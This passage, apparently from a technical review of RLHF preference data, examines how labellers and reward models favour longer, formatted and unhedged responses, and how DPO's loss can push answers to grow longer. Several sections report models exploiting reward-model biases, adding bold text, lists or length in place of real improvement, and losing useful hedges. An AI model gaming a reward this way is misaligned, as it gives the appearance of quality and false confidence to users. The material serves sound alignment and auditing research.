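Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets. Stack contains answers that people wrote on the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more upvotes is treated as the chosen one. RLCD's pairs come from one model given opposite prompts, with no labeller. Whichever dataset was used for training, the test compared eight responses to each prompt, all written by one model.

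The within-prompt correlations were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. To compare them with longer-wins rates, suppose that length and reward are jointly normal among the responses to a prompt. If $\rho$ is their correlation and the labeller picks the higher reward, then for two random responses

$$P(\text{longer wins}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

| Training data | Longer-wins rate in the training labels | Within-prompt correlation of the reward model | Longer-wins rate implied by the correlation |
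|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | about 76% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | about 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | about 73% |

The WebGPT reward model would therefore choose the longer of two responses about three times in four, although its training labels favored the longer one only slightly more than half the time. Some of this increase could come from the model choosing more consistently than the labelers did, and the model may also give length more weight than they did. The training rates alone aren't enough to separate these effects. RLCD's 63.1% is also hard to interpret, because the instruction to be unhelpful presumably produces curt replies, which are often less helpful.

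Singhal and colleagues also tested almost directly whether longer responses win when one model writes them all. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a chat model before preference training, kept the longest, and compared it with an ordinary response from the same model. Language models that simulate human raters judged the pairs, with 500 prompts for each dataset. The longest response won 48% of the time on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 52% on RLCD. Only the Stack result differs significantly from 50%.

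On RLCD prompts, the longest responses averaged 117 tokens and ordinary ones 59, yet doubling the length hardly helped. These judges evidently did not reward length for its own sake, at least when the extra length came only from chance in sampling. The reward models trained on WebGPT and RLCD would have favoured the longer responses much more. An auditor therefore can't assume that a length dependence found with one labeller will appear with another, even on responses from the same model.

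More recent reward models can be far less sensitive to length. Dong and colleagues sampled several responses to each of 2,000 prompts from their own chat model and scored them with two reward models. The average within-prompt correlation between length and reward was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, and 0.06 for one they trained on ten datasets. By the formula above, the longer response would win about 56% of the time under UltraRM-13B and 52% under their model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the lower correlation may be partly due to training datasets in which chosen responses tend to be shorter. In their version of OpenOrca, chosen responses average 165 tokens and rejected ones 261. In UltraInteract, which pairs correct with incorrect reasoning, the averages are closer, at 397 and 417.

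An average correlation near zero does not rule out a preference for longer responses, because opposite tendencies on different prompts can cancel out. Dong and colleagues still found that chat models trained on their own reward model's labels wrote much longer responses than before.

### How the choice of pairs widens the gap

Pairing the best of many responses with the worst, as Dong and colleagues did, widens the length gap even if the labeller stays the same. If length and reward are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the expected length gap is $\rho\, s\, d_N$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of length for the prompt and $d_N$ is the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $N$ normal draws, in standard deviations. $d_N$ is 1.13 for two responses, 2.85 for eight and 3.53 for sixteen, so the best and worst of sixteen have about three times the length gap of a random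 pair. The longer response would also win more often. With UltraRM-13B's correlation of 0.19, its win rate would rise from about 56% in a random pair to about 68% in the best and worst of sixteen, and with a correlation of 0.06, from about 52% to about 56%.

The largest length gap reported for on-policy pairs comes from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In its method, DICE, a DPO-trained model labels its own responses by their implicit reward. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 responses from the current model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, or very roughly 250 tokens, before a length penalty removed almost all of the difference. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so differences between models can't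 explain the gap. If the normal approximation holds, most of the gap comes from comparing extremes, but random pairs with the same labeller would still have a substantial gap of about 330 characters.

The implicit reward reflected more than length. On 500 pairs from the first round of DICE, it agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same preference data. However, GPT-4o may also prefer longer responses, in which case some of the agreement would come from a shared bias.

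### Two accounts of UltraFeedback

Chen and colleagues contrast their 1,031-character gap with UltraFeedback, whose length differences they describe as "almost unbiased". But Dong and colleagues list UltraFeedback's chosen responses at 279.5 tokens and its rejected ones at 211.1. Both sets of pairs come from the same collection, in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt, but the responses were paired differently.

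Dong and colleagues used every pair of responses with different scores, except those they filtered out, for a total of 340,025 pairs from 63,591 prompts. The version of UltraFeedback that developers usually use for DPO has one pair per prompt. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?* that the chosen response is the highest-scoring one and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. Chen and colleagues refer to about 60,000 pairs, which matches this version.

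The worst of the four responses counts for more when every comparison is included. It loses three of the six possible comparisons but is the rejected response in only a third of the possible single pairs. If the three better responses to a prompt have 300 tokens each and the worst has 160, the average gap is 70 tokens over all six comparisons but only 47 over the possible single pairs. Dong and colleagues also dropped comparisons with small score differences, which would widen the gap further if length rises with score.

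Pair construction probably explains only part of the disagreement, because it can also have the opposite effect. If the four responses have 300, 260, 220 and 180 tokens from best to worst, the average gap is 67 tokens across all comparisons but 80 across the single pairs. Chen and colleagues also based their description on the shape of a histogram, which can look centred on zero when differences are widely scattered, even if the mean is some 50 tokens higher. Treating UltraFeedback as length-balanced would be unwise without computing the gap for the exact version in use.

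Neither version shows how GPT-4 judges two responses from the same model. If the stronger models among the four also write longer responses, GPT-4 could produce a gap of this size by rewarding quality alone.

### Replacing external responses with a model's own

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *AIPO*, keeping the prompts and the labeller the same and changing only the source of the responses. They trained the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 by DPO on 60,000 pairs at a time.

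After training on UltraFeedback's own responses with GPT-4's labels, the model gave answers averaging 1,664 characters on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Relabelling the same responses with PairRM, a small model that compares two responses at a time, hardly changed the average, which was 1,623. In a third version, Mistral wrote the responses to the same prompts itself, and the training pairs matched the response PairRM ranked best with the one it ranked worst. The trained model's answers then averaged 2,198 characters, 35% more than with UltraFeedback's responses labelled by PairRM.

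The answers evidently also improved, but much of the apparent improvement depended on the judge favouring longer responses. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, while the length-controlled win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%.

The two responses in each self-generated pair were also much more alike. Shen and colleagues measured similarity with a model that compares texts by meaning, and the average was 0.86 for Mistral's own responses, compared with 0.64 for UltraFeedback's. They suspect that PairRM has trouble ranking such similar responses, and that DPO then pushes the model too hard to tell them apart, which leads to long and less informative answers. The swap does not test this hypothesis.

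The swap shows that the source of the responses can affect output length when the prompts, labeller, starting model and training method stay the same. It does not isolate the effect of using one generator instead of several, because Mistral's responses differ from UltraFeedback's in quality and typical length as well as in how similar they are to one another. Mistral's responses are also on-policy, while UltraFeedback's are not. Pairing the best response with the worst could have added to the effect.

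The swap also does not show that PairRM preferred the longer of Mistral's responses, because output length after training is different from the length gap in the training pairs. Shen and colleagues report the average log-probability of the responses both in total and per token, which allows a crude estimate of that gap. Dividing the total by the per-token figure gives about 402 tokens for the chosen self-generated responses and 407 for the rejected. These are not true average lengths, since responses with less predictable wording count for more, but they do not suggest a large gap. The model may have learned to write longer answers from pairs whose two responses were about equally long.

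Comparing only the two trained models also doesn't show whether training on Mistral's own responses made its answers longer or training on UltraFeedback's made them shorter. Sun and colleagues ran a similar swap on three other models and reported the length before training. They also used UltraFeedback prompts and PairRM labels, but sampled only two responses per prompt, so pairing extremes could not have affected their results.

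| Average answer length in characters, from Sun and colleagues | Before training | After training on UltraFeedback's responses | After training on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,924 | 1,605 | 2,014 |
| Zephyr-7B | 824 | 1,903 | 1,278 |
| Phi-2 | 915 | 983 | 961 |

Llama-3, like Mistral, gave longer answers after training on its own responses than after training on external ones. But about four-fifths of the 409-character difference arose because training on external responses shortened its answers. For Zephyr, training on external responses more than doubled answer length, while training on its own responses increased it by only about half. Training on self-generated pairs therefore does not always produce longer answers than training on mixed-generator pairs.

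All three models wrote longer answers after training on their own responses, by about 5% for Llama-3 and Phi-2 and 55% for Zephyr. Llama-3's length-controlled win rate rose by 9.5 points, almost as much as its raw win rate, so length explains little of its improvement. But Phi-2's length-controlled win rate fell from 5.8% to 4.2%, so its answers apparently got worse.

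## Evidence on formatting and hedging

Researchers have measured formatting and hedging much less often than length in pairs where both responses come from the same model. The available evidence suggests that most labellers favour bold text and lists, and that reward models penalise hedged answers more than people do.

How much an auditor can learn from a result depends on which responses were compared. Direct evidence comes from pairs sampled from one model. Controlled evidence comes from comparing a response with an edited version that adds or removes the feature. This shows that the labeller reacts to the feature, but not how often two unedited samples differ in it. Indirect evidence comes from pairs from different models, where responses with lists may win only because stronger models use lists more.

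### Formatting in natural pairs

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. It looked for recurring differences between responses in Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compared four responses from one Llama model, and estimated how much each difference changed the chance of winning at equal length. Using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 percentage points, for example from 74% to 26%.

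However, the four responses did not all come from the same prompt. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, the model wrote three of the opening responses under an instruction to make them differ, and the fourth was its default response. If the default response had more bullet points and people liked it for some other reason, the estimated effect of bullet points would include part of that preference.

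The indirect evidence supports the same conclusion. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points at equal length on LMArena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted how often such features appear in preferred and unpreferred responses across four datasets. People and GPT-4 both preferred responses with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis, but people did not.

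Zhang and colleagues did not control for length in these counts. In the LMArena data, preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. In the AlpacaEval data, which GPT-4 labelled, the averages were 325 and 239. Some of the apparent preference for formatting could therefore be a preference for length. The larger length gap in GPT-4's data could also explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and people. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, since the 19-point effect on LMArena remained at equal length.

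The biases were weaker in UltraFeedback, even though GPT-4 labelled that dataset too. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 rated four specific qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, instead of giving a general preference.

### Removing the markup from a response

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They collected responses from seven chat models, picked those with a given feature, and made a copy of each with that feature removed. Seven labellers then chose between the two versions. With 200 pairs for each feature, a labeller with no preference would usually choose the formatted version between 43% and 57% of the time.

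| Labeller | Bold text | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| Zephyr (implicit reward) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% |

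All the labellers except Zephyr strongly preferred bold text. For emojis and exclamation marks, the preferences went in both directions. Zhang and colleagues describe FsfairX as unbiased on emojis, but it chose the emoji version in only 15% of pairs, which is as far from indifference as 85%. An audit should look for dislikes as well as preferences.

A reward model can also be almost neutral on length and still strongly prefer certain formatting. FsfairX chose the bold version 95.5% of the time, and it appears to be the reward model from Dong and colleagues whose within-prompt correlation with length was only 0.06. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, preferred bold text less often but lists more often.

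These percentages are a poor measure of how much weight formatting carries relative to other qualities, because a reward model counts as preferring whichever response it scores higher, however small the difference. It is more worrying if formatting can outweigh correctness, and Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some controlled evidence in *SteerRM* that it can. They used matched Markdown and plain-text responses to find the internal signals that respond to markup in six reward models, then suppressed those signals during scoring. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer.

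*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people share these preferences. It is also a controlled study, and it uses the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues proposed. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote was taken as the human preference. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. For list formatting they disagreed on only about 15%, the lowest of the five, and they chose the list version about as often as people did.

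Majority voting makes the human preference look stronger than it is. If each person has an independent 80% chance of preferring the list, a majority of three people will prefer it about 90% of the time. The preference is also weaker in the mixed data used to train these reward models. When only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. This evidence is indirect, and the responses also differed in content.

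### How training amplifies a format preference

A few hundred pairs can be enough to give a reward model a format preference. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted those with bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always chosen. With no added pairs, the reward model preferred the list version in 51% of test pairs. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7%, or at most about 500 pairs, raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, the same additions raised the rate from 57.5% to 61% and then 88%.

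This result comes from a controlled setting, since the model can learn only about formatting from the added pairs. Zhang and colleagues had also removed every pair that might have counteracted them. The same additions would probably have less effect on a dataset where rejected responses also often contain bold text.

They also tested directly what happens when such a reward model labels same-generator pairs. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. They did this with each of four reward models, and each time the trained model used more bold text and lists than before. One of the four was the reward model trained without any formatted pairs, so deleting those pairs had not solved the problem.

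Sampling new responses during training strengthened the formatting bias. Starting from a Llama model that used less formatting, Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts each, sampling from the updated model each round. After one round, the model's formatting bias was about as strong as that of a model trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, and it grew with further rounds. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores new samples throughout training, also produced more formatting than single-round DPO. Best-of-N selection exploited the same biases without any training.

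Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can add formatting more easily than it can improve an answer. Repeated sampling may also produce more pairs in which the reward model's preference for formatting can affect the label. If a share $p$ of a model's responses contain bold text, the probability that exactly one of two random samples contains it is $2p(1-p)$. This is 18% when $p$ is 10% and 50% when $p$ is 50%. The share of pairs in which bold text can decide the label therefore rises as the model uses more bold text, then falls once more than half of its responses contain it.

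These experiments measured the formatting of the trained models' answers, not how well formatting predicted the labels. They show that a format preference can affect training when one model writes both responses, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how strong that preference typically is in same-generator data.

### What labellers do with hedges

Most of the evidence that people dislike hedging is indirect. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I think it's", and of certainty, such as "I'm sure it's". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than the plain texts they were compared with. They also preferred plain texts to those with expressions of certainty, by a similar margin.

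Another of their experiments suggests why. Participants saw an AI system's reply to a difficult question about capital cities and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. When the reply was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Readers already take a plain statement as confident, so adding "I'm certain" does little to increase their reliance on it.

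HH-RLHF, which is close to a same-generator dataset, gives nearly direct evidence on hedging. Movva and colleagues found that responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower at equal length. However, this measure groups unhelpful replies such as "I don't understand the question" with useful but hedged answers such as "it's probably a loose cable."

People don't seem to object to every kind of qualification. In Community Alignment, making an answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics with 21 models, responses with definitive opinions had a win rate 8 points lower. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the topic matters.

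Reward models can penalize hedging much more than their training labels do. In a controlled test, Zhou and colleagues gave a public reward model very short replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies expressed confidence. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, the difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means that the plain reply would win more than 99% of the time. The labels used to train this reward model showed a far smaller preference for plain replies. The length of the test replies may explain part of this discrepancy, since a hedge makes up much of a very short text.

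Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same problem in newer reward models. They tested five reward models on questions from four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers without otherwise changing them. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models preferred the one without the hedge.

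The reward models also made little use of stated confidence as a guide to correctness. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers, recorded which version each reward model scored highest, and correlated this preference with whether the model could pick out the correct answer in the first place. The highest correlation was 0.35, and for one reward model it was close to zero.

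How confident an answer sounds may also affect how people judge its accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chat models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset more carefully. The crowdworkers missed errors more often in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Asking labellers to judge accuracy instead of overall quality may therefore not remove the effect of hedging.

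Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), but better answers may sound more assertive. The study is only loosely controlled, because the instructions changed more than the tone. The instruction to sound uncertain raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error comparison, but the remaining cautious answers still tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims.

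### How length can hide a penalty on hedging

Lists and hedges both add words, so their effects are easy to confuse with the effect of length. If a labeller likes both lists and longer responses, an analysis that leaves out length will exaggerate the preference for lists. If the labeller dislikes hedging, the hedge lowers the score while the extra words raise it, so the same analysis can hide the penalty.

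Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for each word and subtracts 0.3 for each hedge. The table shows four invented pairs. Each difference is the value for the more hedged response minus the value for the less hedged one.

| Invented pair | Extra hedges | Extra words | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 70 | +0.1 |

Write $\Delta H$, $\Delta L$ and $\Delta R$ for the differences in hedges, words and reward. A linear regression of reward on hedges alone, with no constant term, gives a slope of

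$$b_H = \frac{\sum \Delta H\,\Delta R}{\sum (\Delta H)^2} = \frac{0.1 - 0.2 - 0.1 + 0.2}{10} = 0$$

An auditor who used a regression on hedging alone would conclude that the reward model doesn't penalize hedging. A regression on length alone is just as misleading, because its slope is about 0.0004 per word and the preference for length almost disappears from the estimate too. A regression on both features recovers the true values, −0.3 per hedge and 0.01 per word.

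The slope for hedges alone combines two effects:

$$b_H = \beta_H + \beta_L\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sum \Delta H\,\Delta L}{\sum (\Delta H)^2}$$

Here $\beta_H$ and $\beta_L$ are the true effects of a hedge and a word, and $\delta$ is the number of extra words that accompany each extra hedge. In the example $\delta$ is 30, so the extra words add 0.3 per hedge and exactly cancel the hedging penalty. Hedges are shorter than 30 words, but a cautious answer may also be longer because it explains exceptions or alternatives.

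The bias can also go the other way. The cautious answers that Hosking and colleagues studied tended to be shorter, which would make $\delta$ negative. If each extra hedge came with 20 fewer words, the slope for hedges alone would be −0.5, and the auditor would overestimate the penalty. The auditor therefore has to determine the sign of $\delta$ from the dataset under audit.

The dataset counts from Zhou and colleagues probably understate the penalty for hedging. In two of their four datasets, HH-RLHF and WebGPT, the chosen response tends to be longer, which leaves more room for hedges, yet hedges were still less common in chosen texts overall.

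An analysis that uses hedges per 100 words instead of the number of hedges still needs to include length. If two responses have the same number of hedges, the longer one has a lower rate, so a labeller who cared only about length and preferred longer responses could appear to dislike hedging.

The regression coefficient of −0.3 is the effect of replacing seven words of a response with a seven-word hedge, keeping length equal. Adding the same hedge to a finished answer would change its score by −0.23, because the seven extra words raise the score by 0.07. Since hedges add words, a correction that penalises length can discourage useful hedges and make a model overconfident.

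### When these preferences are reasonable

Formatting can make an answer more useful. A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps, and a comparison of three phones may be clearer as a list. People in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose lists about as often as the reward models did, so removing the preference for lists entirely would probably make answers worse for many readers.

However, readers differ in the formatting they prefer. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to lists, and individual annotators differed more on this feature than on any other. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) also reports frequent disagreements about when formatting is appropriate. An auditor's concern is a labeller that chooses lists whatever the task, for example when the user asks for a letter of condolence. Comparing win rates across types of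 prompt can reveal this, but people still have to judge which tasks benefit from a list.

Raters also have good reasons to mark down some hedges. "I think Paris may be the capital of France" expresses doubt about a settled fact. Hedges can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models four-way multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed uncertainty were correct 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. A rater who can't check the facts therefore has some reason to prefer the confident answer.

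But training a model on that preference may remove the hedge and leave the error. The user then gets a wrong answer stated plainly, which readers are much more likely to trust. Fein and colleagues therefore propose that a reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) similarly instructs labellers to consider whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness.

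An auditor can apply this order to pairs matched on correctness. If both responses are correct, a labeller can reasonably prefer the direct one. If both are wrong and the labeller still prefers the direct one, the labeller is rewarding unjustified confidence.

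## Finding where the length dependence comes from

If an auditor finds that length predicts the labels, or that a trained model writes ever longer answers, the right correction depends on the cause. Relabelling the pairs, for example, won't help much if the problem comes from the training loss. There are four likely causes, and several can act at once.

| Possible source | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
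| The labeller rewards length | The longer response wins even when the content is equal | Have another labeller judge the same pairs |
| The two responses differ little in quality | Length affects the outcome most in pairs of similar quality | Compare close pairs with clearly unequal ones, keeping the labeller the same |
| The reward model over-learns length | Its scores follow length more closely than its training labels do | Compare the weight on length in the scores and in the labels |
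| The DPO loss adds up token by token | Answers lengthen although length barely predicts the labels | Train on length-balanced pairs, with and without a correction for token count |

### What the labeller rewards

A labeller may prefer longer responses because they contain more, or simply because they are longer. Hu and colleagues' split of judged quality, mentioned earlier, helps to separate these cases. For a response $z$ to an instruction $x$, they assume that

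$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is desirability, the probability that the labeller would accept the response, and $H$ is information mass, which Hu and colleagues measure by conditional entropy. Conditional entropy is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who knows the prompt. In GPT-4's responses, information mass rose with word count, so a labeller who values information will tend to choose longer responses even if they don't care about length itself.

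An irrelevant fact adds information mass because it is unpredictable, even though it isn't useful. Hu and colleagues rely on desirability to account for relevance. When they had GPT-4 fill its responses with broad, unrelated details, the win rate fell well below 50%, although the information mass was about the same as in ordinary responses. The judge evidently noticed the obvious padding, but marginally relevant advice is harder to classify.

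Longer answers can also win without being better on the most important criterion. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with safety-critical quality. This doesn't prove that the labellers rewarded length itself, since they may have valued thoroughness that the safety ratings didn't measure.

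Even a labeller with a checklist can favour length. Lamparth and colleagues describe a case in which GRPO training with a checklist as the reward made responses longer. Items requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer responses to the same prompt satisfied more of these items, but not more of the items requiring something to be absent. An auditor's checklist should therefore also require the absence of errors and irrelevant material, or the auditor may count padding as content.

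Reward models can also favour shorter answers. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics answers that differed in length but not in correctness. An older model scored the verbose versions higher, while some newer ones scored them lower.

The simplest test is to keep the responses and change the labeller. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) did this with pairs in which the larger model's response had always been chosen. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead made the model's answers about 200 characters longer. In AIPO, replacing GPT-4's labels with PairRM's changed the average answer length by only 41 characters.

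However, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved a limit on what relabelling can reveal. In their model, labeller $k$ judges each response by a perceived reward

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r(x,y) + \theta_k\,\delta(x,y)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the response has some attribute, such as being much longer than the other one, and 0 if not. The number $\theta_k$ is that labeller's bias towards the attribute. If the labellers judge enough pairs in common, the labels determine the differences between their biases but not the average bias. Adding a constant $c$ to the true value of the attribute and subtracting $c$ from every labeller's bias leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

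Suppose two labellers compare responses that are equal except in length. Labeller A's log-odds of picking the longer response are 0.3, and labeller B's are 0.1. The labels are equally consistent with three explanations: length has no value and both labellers are biased towards it, length is worth 0.1 and B is unbiased, or length is worth 0.3 and B is biased against it. Relabelling can show that A favours length more than B does, but the auditor has to examine the content of the responses to find out which explanation is right.

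### When the responses are nearly equal

Two samples from one model are often alike, as the similarity figures from AIPO showed. This suggests the hypothesis that if the two differ little in quality, surface differences such as length decide more of the labels.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) worked out part of the argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that a labeller picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\lvert\Delta r\rvert)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in quality and $\beta$ is the labeller's ability to see it (not the $\beta$ in DPO). If the quality of a model's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with variance $s^2$, the share of correct labels depends only on $\beta^2 s^2$. That share is 67.5% when $\beta^2 s^2$ is 1, 77.8% when it is 4 and 84.3% when it is 10. Less varied responses therefore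 get noisier labels from any given labeller.

They also simulated the problem with a reward model in place of human labellers. For each prompt, they scored ten responses from one model and paired the two in the middle of the ranking as a "similar" pair. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to identify better responses. Randomly drawn pairs had about the same average difference in reward, so ordinary pairs sampled from one model may often be this close.

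None of this work measured length, and noise alone would only push the rate at which the longer response wins towards 50%. Small quality differences can expose a length dependence that the labeller already has, but they can't create one. Suppose a labeller's log-odds rise by 0.5 for whichever response is longer, and that length is unrelated to quality. With this same preference for length, the longer response wins about 54% of the time when $\beta^2 s^2$ is 10, about 59% when it is 1, and 62% when there are no quality differences.

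The auditor can test the hypothesis by comparing pairs of equal content with pairs of unequal content. In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, the longer response won 58.5% of the time when content was equal. It won 55% of the time when content was unequal, giving equal weight to the pairs in which the longer response was better and those in which it was worse. The difference is small but in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

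A labeller who uses length as a tie-breaker would produce a similar pattern, but the length preference would then be stronger in close pairs. In the audit's unequal pairs, being longer added an estimated 0.27 to a response's log-odds of winning. The same preference would make the longer response win about 57% of the equal pairs, well within the margin of error of the observed 58.5%. The audit therefore gives no reason to suspect tie-breaking.

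### What the reward model learns first

A reward model can depend on length more than its training labels do, because length is much easier to learn than correctness. Singhal and colleagues looked for this by tracking each training pair over several passes through the data. They defined the model's confidence on a pair as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over all passes except the first. They grouped pairs by confidence and calculated how often the longer response was chosen in each group.

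The reward model's confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so it had learned little from them. When it was confident, it usually scored the longer response higher, both when its prediction matched the label and when it didn't. The confident errors are stronger evidence of length dependence, because the confident correct predictions could come from pairs in which the longer response was clearly better.

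The pattern was strongest on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues trained a chat model against the WebGPT reward model with PPO, only 2% of the gain in reward remained among responses of similar length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The simulated raters described earlier preferred the resulting chat model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the one trained on the real reward model. These raters may share some of the preference for length, but they didn't favour the longest of eight ordinary responses, so they weren't rewarding length alone.

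A reward model can still favor longer responses when its training data has equal numbers of longer and shorter chosen responses. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the length gaps in RLCD, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. But balancing removed the positive correlation on WebGPT and Stack.

An auditor can compare the reward model's scores with the preference labels on held-out pairs by fitting two regressions. One predicts the labels from the differences in length and content, and the other predicts the score differences from the same two features. For each regression, the auditor divides the weight on length by the weight on content. If that ratio is much higher for the scores than for the labels, the reward model has over-learned length. The raw weight on length is less reliable, because an overconfident reward model exaggerates every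 difference.

### How the DPO loss can favour length

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{\lvert y\rvert} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training has made every token in two responses about 1% more likely, which is a log-ratio of 0.01 per token. The log-ratios add up to 3.0 for a 300-token response and 2.0 for a 200-token response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and 0.2, so the longer response scores higher even though none of its tokens has a higher log-ratio. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same property by saying that DPO implicitly treats every response as having a length of one, however many tokens it contains.

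The sum can also favour the shorter response. If every log-ratio were −0.01, the totals would be −3.0 and −2.0, and the longer response would score lower. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so every response scores zero.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this makes DPO overestimate the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimate it when the chosen response is shorter. They say the longer chosen responses then contribute more to training and make the model verbose. This is partly right, since a chosen response of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms to the gradient, against 200 for a shorter one. But DPO also gives each pair a weight that falls as the reward difference grows. In the example above, the weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.475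 if the longer response were chosen, which slightly offsets the extra terms.

Their experiment is more persuasive than the argument. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT with DPO on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 with the first set and 40.6 with the second. The sets may also have differed in quality, but training on the second set with SamPO, a corrected loss that compares equal numbers of tokens, gave 49.7. Since only the loss had changed, most of the drop came from how DPO handled those pairs.

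Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a proof of length sensitivity. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two whole responses and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L / \partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal L / \partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

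The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length. If the chosen response is longer, the ratio is usually very large and, according to the proof, training will concentrate on making that response more likely. If the rejected response is longer, training will concentrate on making it less likely, which doesn't necessarily make the shorter chosen response more likely.

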